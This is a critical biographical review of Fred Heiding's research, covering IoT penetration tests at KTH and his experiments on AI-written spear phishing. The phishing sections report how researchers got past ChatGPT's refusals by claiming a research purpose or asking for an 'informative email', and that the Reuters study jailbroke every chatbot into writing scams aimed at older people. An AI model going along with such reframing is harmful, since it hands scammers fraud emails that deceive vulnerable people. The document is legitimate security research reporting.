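# Fred Heiding: from device security at KTH to research on AI and cyberattacks at Harvard and after

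## KTH: security tests of household devices

Fredrik Heiding, who publishes as both Fredrik and Fred, is a computer security researcher trained at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He is best known for experiments measuring how well AI-written phishing emails deceive real people. Phishing messages try to trick the recipient into clicking a link, revealing information or sending money. His earlier work at KTH was mostly on household devices such as door locks, garage doors and vacuum cleaners.

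Heiding earned his doctorate in KTH's Division of Network and Systems Engineering. KTH's page on him, *Fredrik Heiding*, gives no starting date, but he was running experiments there by April 2019. The notice for his thesis, *Mitigating AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks on Hardware, Software, and System Users* (2024), lists two supervisors: Pontus Johnson, a professor in the division, and Ulrik Franke, an adjunct professor in media technology and interaction design. His most frequent co-author was KTH researcher Robert Lagerström, who co-wrote most of the eight refereed papers in the university's list of Heiding's publications, *Publikationer av Fredrik Heiding*.

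The group specialized in penetration testing, also called ethical hacking, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. It usually tested household or industrial devices that connect to a network, known collectively as the Internet of Things (IoT). In most cases the researchers bought the device and attacked their own copy.

### The connected-households study

The main result of those years is *Penetration testing of connected households*, which Heiding, Emre Süren, Johannes Olegård and Lagerström published in the journal *Computers & Security* in 2023. Earlier studies had mostly tested one device at a time. Heiding and his co-authors tested 22, in five groups: door locks, cameras, car adapters and garage-door openers, household appliances, and other home devices. They found 17 new vulnerabilities, flaws in hardware or software that an attacker can use,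 and published each as a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The worst scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity in the US National Vulnerability Database. They also noted 52 lesser weaknesses that might become CVEs with more work.

KTH's page on Heiding has a list of "selected" discoveries that includes 17 CVEs. The number and the kinds of device match, so this is very probably the same set. Eleven of the 17 are in a single product, a controller for opening a garage door over the internet. Two more are in one brand of smart lock, two are in a robot vacuum cleaner, and two adapters that plug into a car have one each. If the sets are the same, most of the 22 devices yielded no CVE.

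Most of the flaws were of long-familiar kinds. The garage controller accepted commands from its owner's browser without checking that the owner had meant to send them, so a malicious web page could make the browser send one, such as the command to open the door. The controller also accepted uploaded files without properly checking what they were, and let users with limited access gain more. The locks mishandled guest access when the cloud connection went down. One car adapter derived its Wi-Fi password and its visible network name from the same calculation, so an attacker could work out the password from the name.

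The vacuum cleaner's owner registers it by scanning a QR code with a phone app, which then treats whoever scanned the code as the owner. This is safe only if nobody else can produce the code. The testers found that the code depended only on the device's identification number, and that these numbers followed an easily guessed pattern. A stranger could therefore make a valid code for a cleaner he had never seen, add the cleaner to his own account and take full control of it. A long random secret in the code would have prevented this. Login details also travelled between the device and the maker's server without encryption.

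In the abstract of his thesis, Heiding concludes from these experiments that attackers can easily exploit household devices. That seems right for the five products with CVEs. The conclusion is weaker for connected homes in general, because the researchers picked the 22 products themselves, and such a sample cannot give a failure rate for the market.

### How a test runs

*PatrIoT* (Süren, Heiding and colleagues, 2022) describes the laboratory's working method, which had to address a staffing problem as much as a technical one. Many of the testers were novices, and some left within six months with their work half done, so the next person had to be able to continue it.

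A PatrIoT test has four stages. In planning, the tester decides which parts of the product to attack, reads the documentation and examines the device, often by taking it apart. In threat modeling, the tester divides the product into seven surfaces (hardware, built-in software, radio, network services, web pages, cloud connection and phone app) and checks each against a list of 100 common weaknesses. Süren and colleagues compiled that list by matching a well-known catalogue of ten IoT risks to a much longer standard catalogue of weakness types. In exploitation, the tester carries out the attacks, because a suspected flaw may be harmless and several small flaws chained together can be serious. The last stage is the report, which includes the attacks that failed.

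To decide what to attack first, the tester gives each suspected weakness a value from 1 to 3 for impact, for coverage (how many users it affects) and for simplicity (how easy the attack is), and then calculates

risk = (impact + coverage + 3 × simplicity) / 5.

A score above 2.5 is high and a score below 2 is low. Simplicity counts three times because it replaces three separate items in an older scheme. This weighting has some odd results. A flaw that would let an attacker run any program on every unit sold, but only after somebody writes the attack from scratch, scores (3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 1.8, which is low. A data leak that affects a handful of users, with ready-made attack code online, scores (1 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 2.2, which is medium. Süren and colleagues partly concede the problem, saying they would rather spend time on a low-scoring flaw that lets an attacker run code or bypass a login than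 on a high-scoring one that only knocks a device offline. They also prefer the industry's standard severity score where a tester can calculate it, and offer their own formula for testers who can't yet.

They tried the method in seven tests. An AI robot and a Samsung refrigerator sent some of their traffic unencrypted, and a small drone came with no Wi-Fi password by default. A Yale door lock and an air-quality sensor passed. The laboratory tested a Xiaomi security camera twice. It withstood attacks over the network and through its built-in software, because the maker had fixed the previous version's flaws. But a tester who opened the case and connected to contacts on the circuit board got full control and found the household's Wi-Fi password in plain text, which a network test alone would have missed. Süren and colleagues also conclude that PatrIoT lets inexperienced testers make quick progress.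 That is plausible, but they had no comparison group working without it.

In the reporting stage, the tester documents the flaw, with evidence and a timetable, and sends the report to the maker directly or through a bug bounty program, an intermediary that handles such reports. The maker then has time to produce a fix before the details become public; Süren and colleagues put the generally accepted maximum at 90 days. To get a CVE number, the tester applies to the maker if it can issue them, and otherwise to MITRE, the American organization that runs the catalogue. A user's mistake, such as leaving encryption switched off, doesn't qualify, because the maker has nothing to repair. But if the device shipped with encryption off, or has no such setting, the tester reports the problem to the maker.

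### Login blocking, ethics and a map of the field

In April 2019, Heiding, Omer and colleagues tested two ways of protecting connected devices, which they described in *Securing IoT Devices using Geographic and Continuous Login Blocking* (2020). They rented Amazon servers in Virginia to stand in for the devices and set them up as honeypots, decoy machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact and that record whoever tries. They ran eight unprotected honeypots for five days and, later that month, eight protected ones for another five. Seven of the protected honeypots refused every connection from outside the United States. The eighth blocked any address with three failed logins within 24 hours, a measure against programs that guess passwords by trying thousands of them.

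The unprotected machines recorded about 100,000 attacks and the protected ones 6,184, or 94 percent fewer. The one machine with login blocking recorded 189 attacks, against an average of 23,608 on the two unprotected machines of the same type. The geographic block cut attacks by between 87 and 99.8 percent, depending on the type of honeypot.

The measured effect of the geographic block is probably too large. Excluding the honeypots that specialized in password guessing, 23.6 percent of the attacks on the unprotected machines came from inside the United States, and the block doesn't stop those. It should therefore have cut attacks on those machines by about three quarters, but they fell by almost nine tenths. Perhaps the second period was quieter, or perhaps the records of which address belongs to which country disagreed. Running both sets of machines at the same time would have settled the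 first possibility. Attackers can also get around the block by using an American address. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the block only as an addition to other defenses. They reasonably argue for it on the grounds that the owner of a smart refrigerator is nearly always in the same country as the refrigerator.

*Ethical Principles for Designing Responsible Offensive Cyber Security Training* (Heiding and Lagerström, 2020) proposes five principles for designing courses in penetration testing, so that students learn when and how they may use the techniques as well as the techniques themselves. Such courses were popular, and a graduate with bad intentions could do severe damage to organizations or civilians. Heiding and Lagerström drew on a review of ethical studies in related fields and asked security experts to check and refine the principles. Agreement among experts is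 a reasonable test of whether the principles are sensible, but not of whether students behave better after taking such a course, which would be much harder to find out.

Heiding's other large project at KTH was a survey of the research literature on penetration testing and vulnerability assessment, published in 2023 with Sotirios Katsikeas and Lagerström. The thesis abstract gives its size as 23,459 articles, while a KTH news item, Smedslund (2023), *500 000 articles on ethical hacking analysed*, gives half a million. According to the notes that accompany the project's code, Katsikeas, Johnson and colleagues, *Research Communities Atlas*, the team's program searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and collected 537,629 articles published between 1975 and 2022. The final synthesis included 23,459 of them. The larger figure counts search results, so the headline overstates how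 many articles the team analysed.

Nobody needed to read the 23,459 articles. The program built a network of authors from their citations, and a standard algorithm divided it into groups with many links inside and few between them. This produced 16 research communities, including smart grids, software vulnerabilities, malware and the Internet of Things, with 126 smaller ones inside them. Heiding told Smedslund that four of the five most active universities in the field were Chinese, and that the interest in power grids reflected how critical they are to many countries. According to Smedslund, the main conclusion is that cybersecurity needs more investment. That may be true, but a citation map is poor evidence for it, because it shows what researchers write about and whom they cite, and very little about whether governments and companies spend enough.

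### Two claims in the biographies

KTH's biography of Heiding says his research contributed to discovering "more than 30" CVEs. *Fred Heiding*, a later biography from the Belfer Center, the Harvard Kennedy School research center where he became a postdoctoral fellow, says he assisted in discovering more than 45 "critical computer vulnerabilities (CVEs)". Neither page has a full list. Both figures are plausible, since Süren and colleagues reported tests of more than 30 devices in two years and dozens of vulnerabilities. But "critical" is the wrong word for CVEs in general, because a CVE number identifies a flaw without rating its severity, and KTH's own selection includes some fairly modest ones.

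"Assisted" should also be taken literally, because students did much of the laboratory's device testing. Viable Cities, a Swedish program for sustainable cities that hosted a KTH project on the security of smart buildings, lists KTH student theses on hacking a robot vacuum cleaner, several smart locks and a smart garage. Madeleine Berner wrote the garage thesis, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT covered her discovery in July 2020. Her thesis is probably the source of many or all of the 11 garage entries, which would make a good part of Heiding's count shared work.

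The other claim is much harder to verify. The KTH and Belfer biographies and a 2024 conference biography, Black Hat's *Fred Heiding*, all state in nearly the same words that he got media attention in early 2022 for "hacking the King of Sweden and the Swedish European Commissioner". None of them identifies the newspaper or broadcaster, the device or account he got into, or who had agreed to it. Because their wording is so similar, the three biographies count as one source, presumably Heiding himself.

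The closest documented event is a symposium on cyber defense at KTH, described in the university's *Vulnerability and security in focus* (3 May 2022). The King, the Queen and the Crown Princess watched Viktor Engström, a student at KTH's Ethical Hacking Center, break into a mobile phone within five minutes. KTH does not identify the phone as the King's, and it mentions neither Heiding nor a Commissioner. Heiding's supervisor, Pontus Johnson, opened the day, so there may be a connection, but it is just as possible that the biographies refer to a different demonstration. A hack by prior agreement would fit the way the KTH group worked, but that is a guess, and the claim is best attributed to the biographies.

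## Harvard's engineering school: from devices to AI-written phishing

In 2022 Heiding moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work at Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences while remaining a KTH student. According to a biography from his later Belfer Center years, he spent the last two years of his doctorate at Harvard as a visiting scholar, and the degree is from KTH. The dates come from biographies, but the double affiliation is better documented. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a white paper by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues for a 2023 conference talk, lists him at both universities. A later Geneva Centre for Security Policy profile, *Dr Fred Heiding*, calls him a former "doctoral and postdoctoral researcher" at Harvard, which a reader could easily take to mean that his doctorate was from Harvard.

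He explained his change of subject in Redefining CyberSecurity's *Hacking Humans Using LLMs with Fredrik Heiding* (2023), a podcast interview recorded before he spoke at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Companies he met while testing devices admired the work but told him they didn't much care about it, because their real problem was employees who made mistakes however secure the equipment was. He slowly began to look into security training and social engineering, the manipulation of people instead of machines.

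Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can write and answer in ordinary language. In the same interview, Heiding recalled researchers asking an LLM for a reference and getting one that looked perfect but didn't exist. Scams only need to look real, so he expected LLMs to be good at writing them, which gave him a specific question to study.

### Schneier, Vishwanath and the V-Triad

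Two of his co-authors were much better known than he was. One was Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard Kennedy School. In a *Wired* piece shared that April by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard center for internet research, Schneier said he expected chatbots to widen the pool of victims, because many more people will believe a subtle, flexible scammer than a king of Nigeria with a billion dollars to give away. The phishing study tested a large part of that idea by examining whether a chatbot's emails work on people who would ignore a crude one.

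Arun Vishwanath, a behavioral scientist and former tenured professor at the University at Buffalo, contributed the psychology. He told the podcast publisher KBI.Media that he was already studying how to get people to do things with technology when his university received one of the early spear phishing attacks (phishing written for a particular person using information about them). By the time of the study, he was at Avant Research Group, a Buffalo security consultancy, and had written *The Weakest Link*. According to the law firm Barclay Damon's podcast, the book covers how to diagnose, detect and defend against phishing.

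The book contains the V-Triad, his set of rules for what makes a deceptive email convincing. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, illustrate one of its parts with an email that offers students a link to next semester's class schedule, and the same email will do for all three:

- Credibility is whether the message looks legitimate. The schedule email should have the university's logo and colors, the student's name and no spelling mistakes.
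- Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to receive it now. A perfect copy of the email fails if the student attends another university, and works best in the week when students expect their schedules.
- Customizability is whether the message behaves as the recipient expects when he interacts with it. The link should look like the university's other links and lead to the usual kind of login page.

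A defender can use the same list to decide where people ought to be more suspicious.

### The 2023 experiment

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath ran the study with Jeremy Bernstein and Peter Park of MIT. They recruited people with flyers and emails around university campuses and offered each a $5 Amazon gift card. At sign-up, participants named their hobbies, the brands they had recently bought from and the newsletters they received. They agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but the researchers didn't tell them that the emails would be imitation phishing or that their clicks would be recorded. Harvard's ethics board had reviewed the plan, and participants got a full explanation afterwards. The team removed duplicates and bots, which it identified because they finished a five-minute survey in under 30 seconds. This left 112 people.

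The researchers randomly divided them into four groups and sent each group an offer of a Starbucks gift card. The control group got an existing phishing email from the internet. The second group got an email that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote from a one-sentence request. The third got an email that the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, with a logo, a short text, the university's name and an unsubscribe link. The fourth got a GPT-4 email that the researchers had improved using the V-Triad, by adding a logo and rewording the request until the result was good. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person checks or edits the AI's output before anyone uses it.

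ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email. In early 2023 the researchers could get around this by saying they were researchers, and when an update stopped that from working, they asked for an "informative email" instead. Heiding and his co-authors argue that this kind of safeguard is hard to fix, because a good phishing email differs from a marketing email only in its purpose, and a model that refused to write either would be useless to honest businesses.

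The main measure was the click-through rate, the share of recipients who pressed the link.

| Email | Click-through rate, everyone counted | Click-through rate, inactive participants dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad, by hand | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 improved with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

There are two columns because only 77 of the 112 answered the follow-up email and claimed their reward. Heiding and colleagues suspected that many of the others rarely checked their inbox, so they also calculated the rates without people who had neither clicked nor answered. This can only raise a rate, because it removes only non-clickers. It may also wrongly exclude people who recognized the Starbucks email as phishing, since they had good reason to ignore a second message promising a gift card.

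The human experts' email did better than the one GPT-4 wrote alone by either way of counting, since the lowest figure for the experts' email is well above the highest for GPT-4's. The team had expected similar click-through rates for the two, according to the announcement of the Black Hat talk, which the podcast reproduced. Heiding and his co-authors also cite a test by IBM's X-Force security team in which humans again did better than AI, but by a smaller margin.

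Their claim that the combined method did as well as the experts or better is much weaker. With everyone counted, the improved GPT-4 email did far worse than the handwritten one. It did better only after the correction, which, judging by the published percentages, removed nearly half of the people who were sent that email. GPT-4's advantage over the old phishing email is also small, at about three extra clicks with about 28 people in each group.

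The experiment also used only one email for each of the four methods, so differences in the results could reflect the particular emails as well as the methods. GPT-4's email left out the university's name, although the request had mentioned it. A slightly different request fixed this in the improved version, and a patient attacker would have fixed it too. The personalization was mild, since everyone in a group got the same text apart from their names.

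Participants' explanations of their choices often contradicted each other. The free gift card attracted some and made others suspicious. Eight people found the sender's address odd, though some of them may have looked at it only when asked. Only one participant mentioned the footer, which stated that the email came from a research study and not from Starbucks.

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), a magazine article for managers, replaced the ranges with their midpoints: 37 percent for GPT-4, 74 percent for the V-Triad and 62 percent for the two combined. The article also states that 60 percent of participants "fell victim to artificial intelligence (AI)-automated phishing". That is close to the combined figure, which is for emails that people had improved. The figure for the automated emails was 37 percent, so the claim is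 wrong by the article's own numbers.

Heiding expected the gap to close soon. In *Phishing will increase with AI*, a KTH news item from November 2023, he predicted that within one to two years anyone would be able to create personalized scam emails. In a later study by his group, summarized in the security magazine Lawfare, AI did as well as or better than people, so he was about right. He also pointed to the hack of the MGM casinos, which happened a few weeks after his Black Hat talk and cost the company an estimated $100 million. The attackers got in by deceiving employees, but he offered no evidence that they had used AI, so the case supports his concern about deception more than his concern about LLMs.

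### LLMs as detectors

The team also tested whether LLMs could protect people from phishing. They gave 16 phishing emails and four genuine marketing emails to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, all as plain text. They asked each model what each email was for, how suspicious it was, how to answer it and whether an AI had written it.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Claude did best, but when asked only about an email's purpose, it recognized three of the four ordinary phishing emails and just one of the four by GPT-4. When asked how suspicious the email was, it caught all four of GPT-4's and all eight that followed the V-Triad. Bard was erratic. Its estimate often rose by 10 to 20 points when the researchers repeated the question, until it rated even harmless emails as certain to be malicious. The samples are tiny, and Heiding and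 colleagues present the percentages only as an indication.

Their comparison with human detection is less useful, because they counted every participant who didn't click as having detected the phishing, including people who never opened the email or didn't like Starbucks. Claude's advice was more impressive than its score. It suggested checking the company's official website for the offer, which protects the user even when the model has misjudged the email.

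By the summer of 2024, Heiding doubted that LLMs would help defenders much against phishing. In Redefining CyberSecurity's *How AI-Enhanced Phishing Changes the Economic Dynamics of Phishing Attacks*, he argued that good spam filters already caught more than 95 percent of phishing, which leaves LLMs little to add, and that busy people won't consult a chatbot about every email. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws in code, but nobody can patch the flaws in human judgment that phishing exploits.

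### What an attack costs

The study's other contribution was economic. Heiding and his co-authors estimated how much an attacker must earn from each person who clicks in order to break even:

break-even revenue = (hours of work × hourly wage) / (number of emails × click-through rate)

They valued the attacker's time at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage in January 2024, and assumed 112 emails.

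| Attack | Minutes of work | Assumed click-through rate | Break-even revenue per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 15 | 19% | $0.41 |
| Phishing by AI | 5 | 30% | $0.09 |
| Spear phishing by hand | 590 | 66% | $4.60 |
| Spear phishing by AI, with human help | 127 | 43% | $1.52 |
| Spear phishing by AI, research automated | 15 | 66% | $0.12 |

If a click is worth $2 to the attacker, spear phishing by hand loses money, while the AI-assisted kind makes a profit even though it fools fewer people. In general, attacking a person is profitable when p × r > c, where p is the chance of success, r the revenue from a success and c the cost of the attempt, so anything that raises p or lowers c makes more people worth attacking. The wage hardly matters. The 2023 preprint, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, used $100 an hour, which makes every figure about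 three times as high but doesn't change the comparisons.

The times matter much more, and they are rough estimates. The team based both the 590 and the 127 minutes on how long participants took to fill in the sign-up survey, as a stand-in for how long an attacker would need to find the same information. It is unclear why the AI-assisted attack saves almost eight hours when both used the same survey. The last row, the most alarming one, was a forecast. The team had not yet tested automated research and assumed it would work as well as spear phishing by hand. If that assumption holds, automation saves more as the number of recipients grows, because manual work increases with each recipient and automated work barely does. For a million recipients, the team put the break-even figure for automated spear phishing at about a thousandth of a cent, while the figure for manual spear phishing is still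 $4.60.

### The 31 attacks and the thesis

Heiding returned to household devices in the fourth paper of his thesis, *A Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Conduct Cyberattacks*, which KTH's publication list records as a manuscript by him alone. He built a framework for judging how well LLMs can attack hardware and software, and tested it in 31 AI-automated attacks on devices from connected homes. In the thesis abstract, Heiding reports that LLMs can make such attacks cheaper but do not significantly increase their damage or scalability.

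This differs from his conclusion about phishing, where lower cost itself made large-scale attacks possible. A likely reason is that a spear phisher has to do new work for every victim, while someone who has found a flaw in a door lock can use it on every lock of that model. Automation therefore removes the main limit on spear phishing, but the device attack could already spread without it. Thirty-one attacks with 2024 models were not enough to show how long this result would hold, and Heiding wrote that he expected later LLMs to change it. Later models did change it. AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities on a scale far beyond human capability, according to *AI-driven Cyber Threats*, a 2026 report from the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA).

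Heiding defended the thesis in Stockholm on 10 October 2024. Andreas Jacobsson of Malmö University was the opponent, the outside academic who questions the candidate in public at a Swedish defense. By then Heiding had begun a fellowship at Harvard Kennedy School. According to his Black Hat biography from that August, he was also teaching on a Harvard Business School course about generative AI and leading the cybersecurity division of a student AI safety group.

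The thesis covers attacks on systems and attacks on the people who use them. The literature review maps the research field, the connected-households study and the 31 attacks deal with systems, and the phishing study deals with users. "AI-Enabled" in the thesis title fits the later half of the work better than the earlier, since people did the household tests with ordinary penetration testing. Those tests are still relevant to a thesis about AI because they show what human testers could do to such devices before Heiding used an LLM for the job.

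## The Belfer Center: testing AI phishing on volunteers

In the second half of 2024, Heiding moved from Harvard's engineering school to the Kennedy School, Harvard's public policy school, as a postdoctoral fellow in the Belfer Center's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program (DETS). His Black Hat biography from that August lists him at the engineering school, and a paper he and his colleagues posted on 30 November lists him at the Kennedy School. According to the Belfer Center, his work combines technical computer security with business and policy. His main experiments there continued his phishing research.

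In the November paper he tested spear phishing in which AI also researches the victim, which the 2023 study had only forecast. His main new collaborator was Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher with no institutional affiliation at the time. Lermen had previously studied how easily people can undo the safety training of Meta's openly available models. The two shared the design, programming, experiment and writing, while Schneier and Vishwanath supervised.

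### The study of 101 volunteers

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around university campuses, much as in 2023, and again told them only to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their university and field when they signed up.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The control group got an ordinary spam email, which the team had reworded until email programs stopped blocking it. The second group got an email by human experts, who followed the V-Triad and a well-known list of persuasion techniques. The third and fourth groups got emails from an automated system, which worked in stages:

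- An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for the participant, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on the profile.
- The system sent the email and recorded whether the recipient clicked the link, which led to a harmless survey.

In the third group the system worked alone. In the fourth, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the email first.

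| Email | People who clicked | Click-through rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human-in-the-loop | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages. Heiding and colleagues give the sizes of the two AI groups the other way round, which doesn't fit their percentages. The same number of people clicked in both AI groups, so the two-point gap between their click rates is due only to the groups' different sizes. The human editors changed the text of 48 percent of the emails in their group, but three quarters of these changes were as small as replacing a word or two. Heiding and colleagues conclude that human help is becoming redundant, which seems reasonable for emails of this kind.

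The system's research was accurate and useful for 88 percent of participants, based on a manual check of 51 profiles, according to *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. That works out to about 45 accurate and useful profiles, four about the right person but with little useful information, and two with wrong information. The researchers graded the profiles themselves, and the participants had made the search easier by naming their university and field. A real attacker often has these details too, for example from a staff directory.

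### How close the AI came to the experts

Heiding and colleagues write that the AI performed "on par" with human experts. With about 25 people in a group, a rate of 54 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of nearly 20 points. The margin on the difference between two such groups is about 28 points, so the AI could have been much worse or much better than the experts. The team had calculated beforehand that 100 to 125 participants would be enough to detect a large effect, such as the one between the AI and the control email. Showing that two good emails work equally well takes far more people. To measure the difference to within ten points, the team would have needed about 190 in each group.

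The comparison was also uneven. The experts wrote a single email, inviting students of any subject to work as research assistants, and sent it to their whole group. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, often about that person's own research. The experiment compared a good mass email with individually written ones, so it can't show how well experts would have done with a profile of each recipient. Heiding and colleagues say that the experts' email is unlikely to work on a larger and more varied audience.

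In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake extended the link from the intended phrase to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38 percent) who got the email as planned. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link attracted attention, or that a human slip made the email look more genuine. With so few people, the difference may also be chance. But if the mistake did increase clicks, the headline figure overstates how well the experts' intended email worked, and the AI may have done better.

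The AI's lead over the control email is much more certain, because the gap of 42 points is far too large to be chance. But the control email was easy to beat. The printed version advertises a $320 workshop starting on 1 February 2024, while the printed expert and AI emails have deadlines in November 2024. If all the emails went out in the same weeks, the control group received an offer for a course that had ended months earlier.

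Heiding, Lermen and colleagues partly responded to these problems in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). They added confidence intervals to the chart of results and mentioned the link mistake in the main text, although the analysis of it is still in the appendix. They kept "on par", however, and did not discuss how wide the intervals are. Their replies to readers on LessWrong are about law and misuse, not the sample size or the experts' single email.

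They also present the result as progress since 2023, when GPT-4 alone got 30 percent and the experts got 69 percent, counting all participants. AI writing surely improved in that year, but the gain isn't a clean measure of better models, because the two experiments had different participants and different offers, and in 2024 the AI had a profile of each person. The experts' rate fell by 15 points between the studies, which gives some idea of how much such figures change for reasons other than better models.

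### Detection

The team also had LLMs rate how suspicious 381 emails were, 363 of them phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It caught every email by the AI models and the experts, and its roughly ten misses were all ordinary phishing emails from public collections and an author's inbox. GPT-4o caught only 15 percent of the AI emails that the team had sent to participants.

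This result is better than Heiding's doubts about LLM detectors that summer would suggest. But only 18 of the emails were genuine. Zero false alarms in 18 emails is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15 percent, and a filter that hid one in seven real emails would be useless. In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues admit that the collection is too lopsided for claims about general email filtering. They still conclude that the technology is "ready and effective", a claim that 18 genuine emails are too few to support.

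### The estimate of 50 times higher profits

The 2023 study had calculated how much a click must earn for an attacker to break even. For the new study, the team estimated profit per hour, which also depends on how many clicks lead to money. In simplified form:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (p × q × payoff − cost per email) − hourly wage

Here p is the click-through rate and q is the share of clicks that earn the attacker anything. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. Heiding and colleagues assumed a payoff of $136 per successful fraud, an industry estimate. They found no credible figures for q, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, with a low estimate of 0.6 percent, a middle estimate of 2.35 percent and a high estimate of 7.9 percent. An email took 30 minutes of work for an expert and one minute for the AI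 system. The AI emails cost five cents each and the others one cent.

With the middle value of q, an AI email earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.05, or about $1.67. Sixty emails an hour earn about $100, which is $65.70 more than the average American hourly wage of $34.55. An email written by an expert earns slightly more, $1.72, but an expert writes only two an hour and so makes $31.10 an hour less than the average wage.

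The estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is for large campaigns. The closest hourly profits are $338.60 for AI and $6.10 for experts, a ratio of about 55, assuming the highest value of q and a Russian wage. Small changes in the assumptions can change this ratio a lot because the experts' profit is close to zero. The journal version replaced the Russian wage with a lower global average, which reduces the ratio to 36, while the middle value of q gives about 80. At American wages the experts lose money in every case, so the ratio can't be calculated.

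The 30-minute figure is a bigger problem. It is the time needed to research and write to one person, but the 54 percent click-through rate comes from one email that the experts sent to 24 people. That works out to 75 seconds per recipient, and the experts' profit at the American wage becomes about $48 an hour, not far below the AI's. The AI's real economic advantage is with audiences too varied for a single email. The study assumed this important advantage but didn't measure it.

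The team also counted the cost of building the system, which it estimated at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. With this cost included, an attacker on the Russian wage would break even at 2,859 targets with the highest q and at 54,123 with the lowest. The calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so Heiding and colleagues say their profit estimates are probably too high for every method.

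### The Reuters study of older people

In 2025 Heiding and Lermen worked with the Reuters journalists Steve Stecklow and Poppy McPherson to test AI phishing on older people. Reuters published its account as *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, and Heiding and Lermen wrote the academic version, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). "Jailbreaking" means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The chatbots mostly refused openly fraudulent requests, but the testers eventually got every chatbot to help.

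The reporters produced several dozen emails with five chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. The 108 unpaid volunteers, who had agreed to take part in a behavioral study on emails, came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Each received one to three of the emails, with lures such as a discount program for seniors. Twelve people (11 percent) clicked, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 18 percent.

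Heiding and Lermen write that the emails "compromised" these 12 people, which is too strong. The link led to a page explaining the study, so nobody could enter a password or card number. A click shows that the email got past the reader's first suspicion, which a scammer needs, but most frauds need the victim to do more. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician named Thomas Gan, told Reuters that he couldn't explain why he had clicked on an offer of discounts he didn't need. In a real scam the previous Christmas, he had entered his card details, and his bank blocked the charge. Even with the highest value of q from the earlier economic model, 12 clicks would produce about one paying victim.

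AI wrote all the emails and all the volunteers were older people, so the study can't show that AI emails deceive older people better than a scammer's own emails do, or that older people are easier to deceive than anyone else. Reuters mentions for comparison that clients of Proofpoint, a security company, fooled their employees with 5.8 percent of the test emails they sent. But that rate is per email, while the 11 percent is per person. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails, so their rate per email was 4.5 percent, slightly below Proofpoint's.

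The true rate could be higher or lower than the one measured. Reuters points out that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised the measured rate. Heiding and Lermen think that volunteers who knew they were in a study on emails, and got several within a few days, were probably more careful than usual. Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails by Meta's chatbot and none were on emails by ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but these differences mean little because the study wasn't designed to compare chatbots.

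Heiding and Lermen are also more pessimistic about detection here than Heiding's group was in the study of 101 people. They argue that a scam and an honest message can have identical text, so no filter can reliably tell them apart by content alone, and that attackers can rewrite an email until the detector accepts it. They prefer systems that prove who sent a message. Their argument is hard to reconcile with calling LLM detectors "ready and effective" a few months later. The pessimistic argument looks stronger, because the detection test included no attackers trying to evade the detector.

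### How later studies compare

The most useful comparison is a much larger field experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's security training. Their system searched the web for each email address, wrote a profile and then an email, much as Heiding's had done. Ten percent of recipients clicked in these personalized emails, compared with about 4 percent for generic emails, whether written by a person or an AI.

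Czybik and colleagues' results support two of Heiding's main findings, that personalized AI emails work much better than generic ones and that they cost almost nothing. They put the cost at about three cents per email, close to Heiding's figure of five cents. Their click-through rates were far lower than his, but the university had told its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming.

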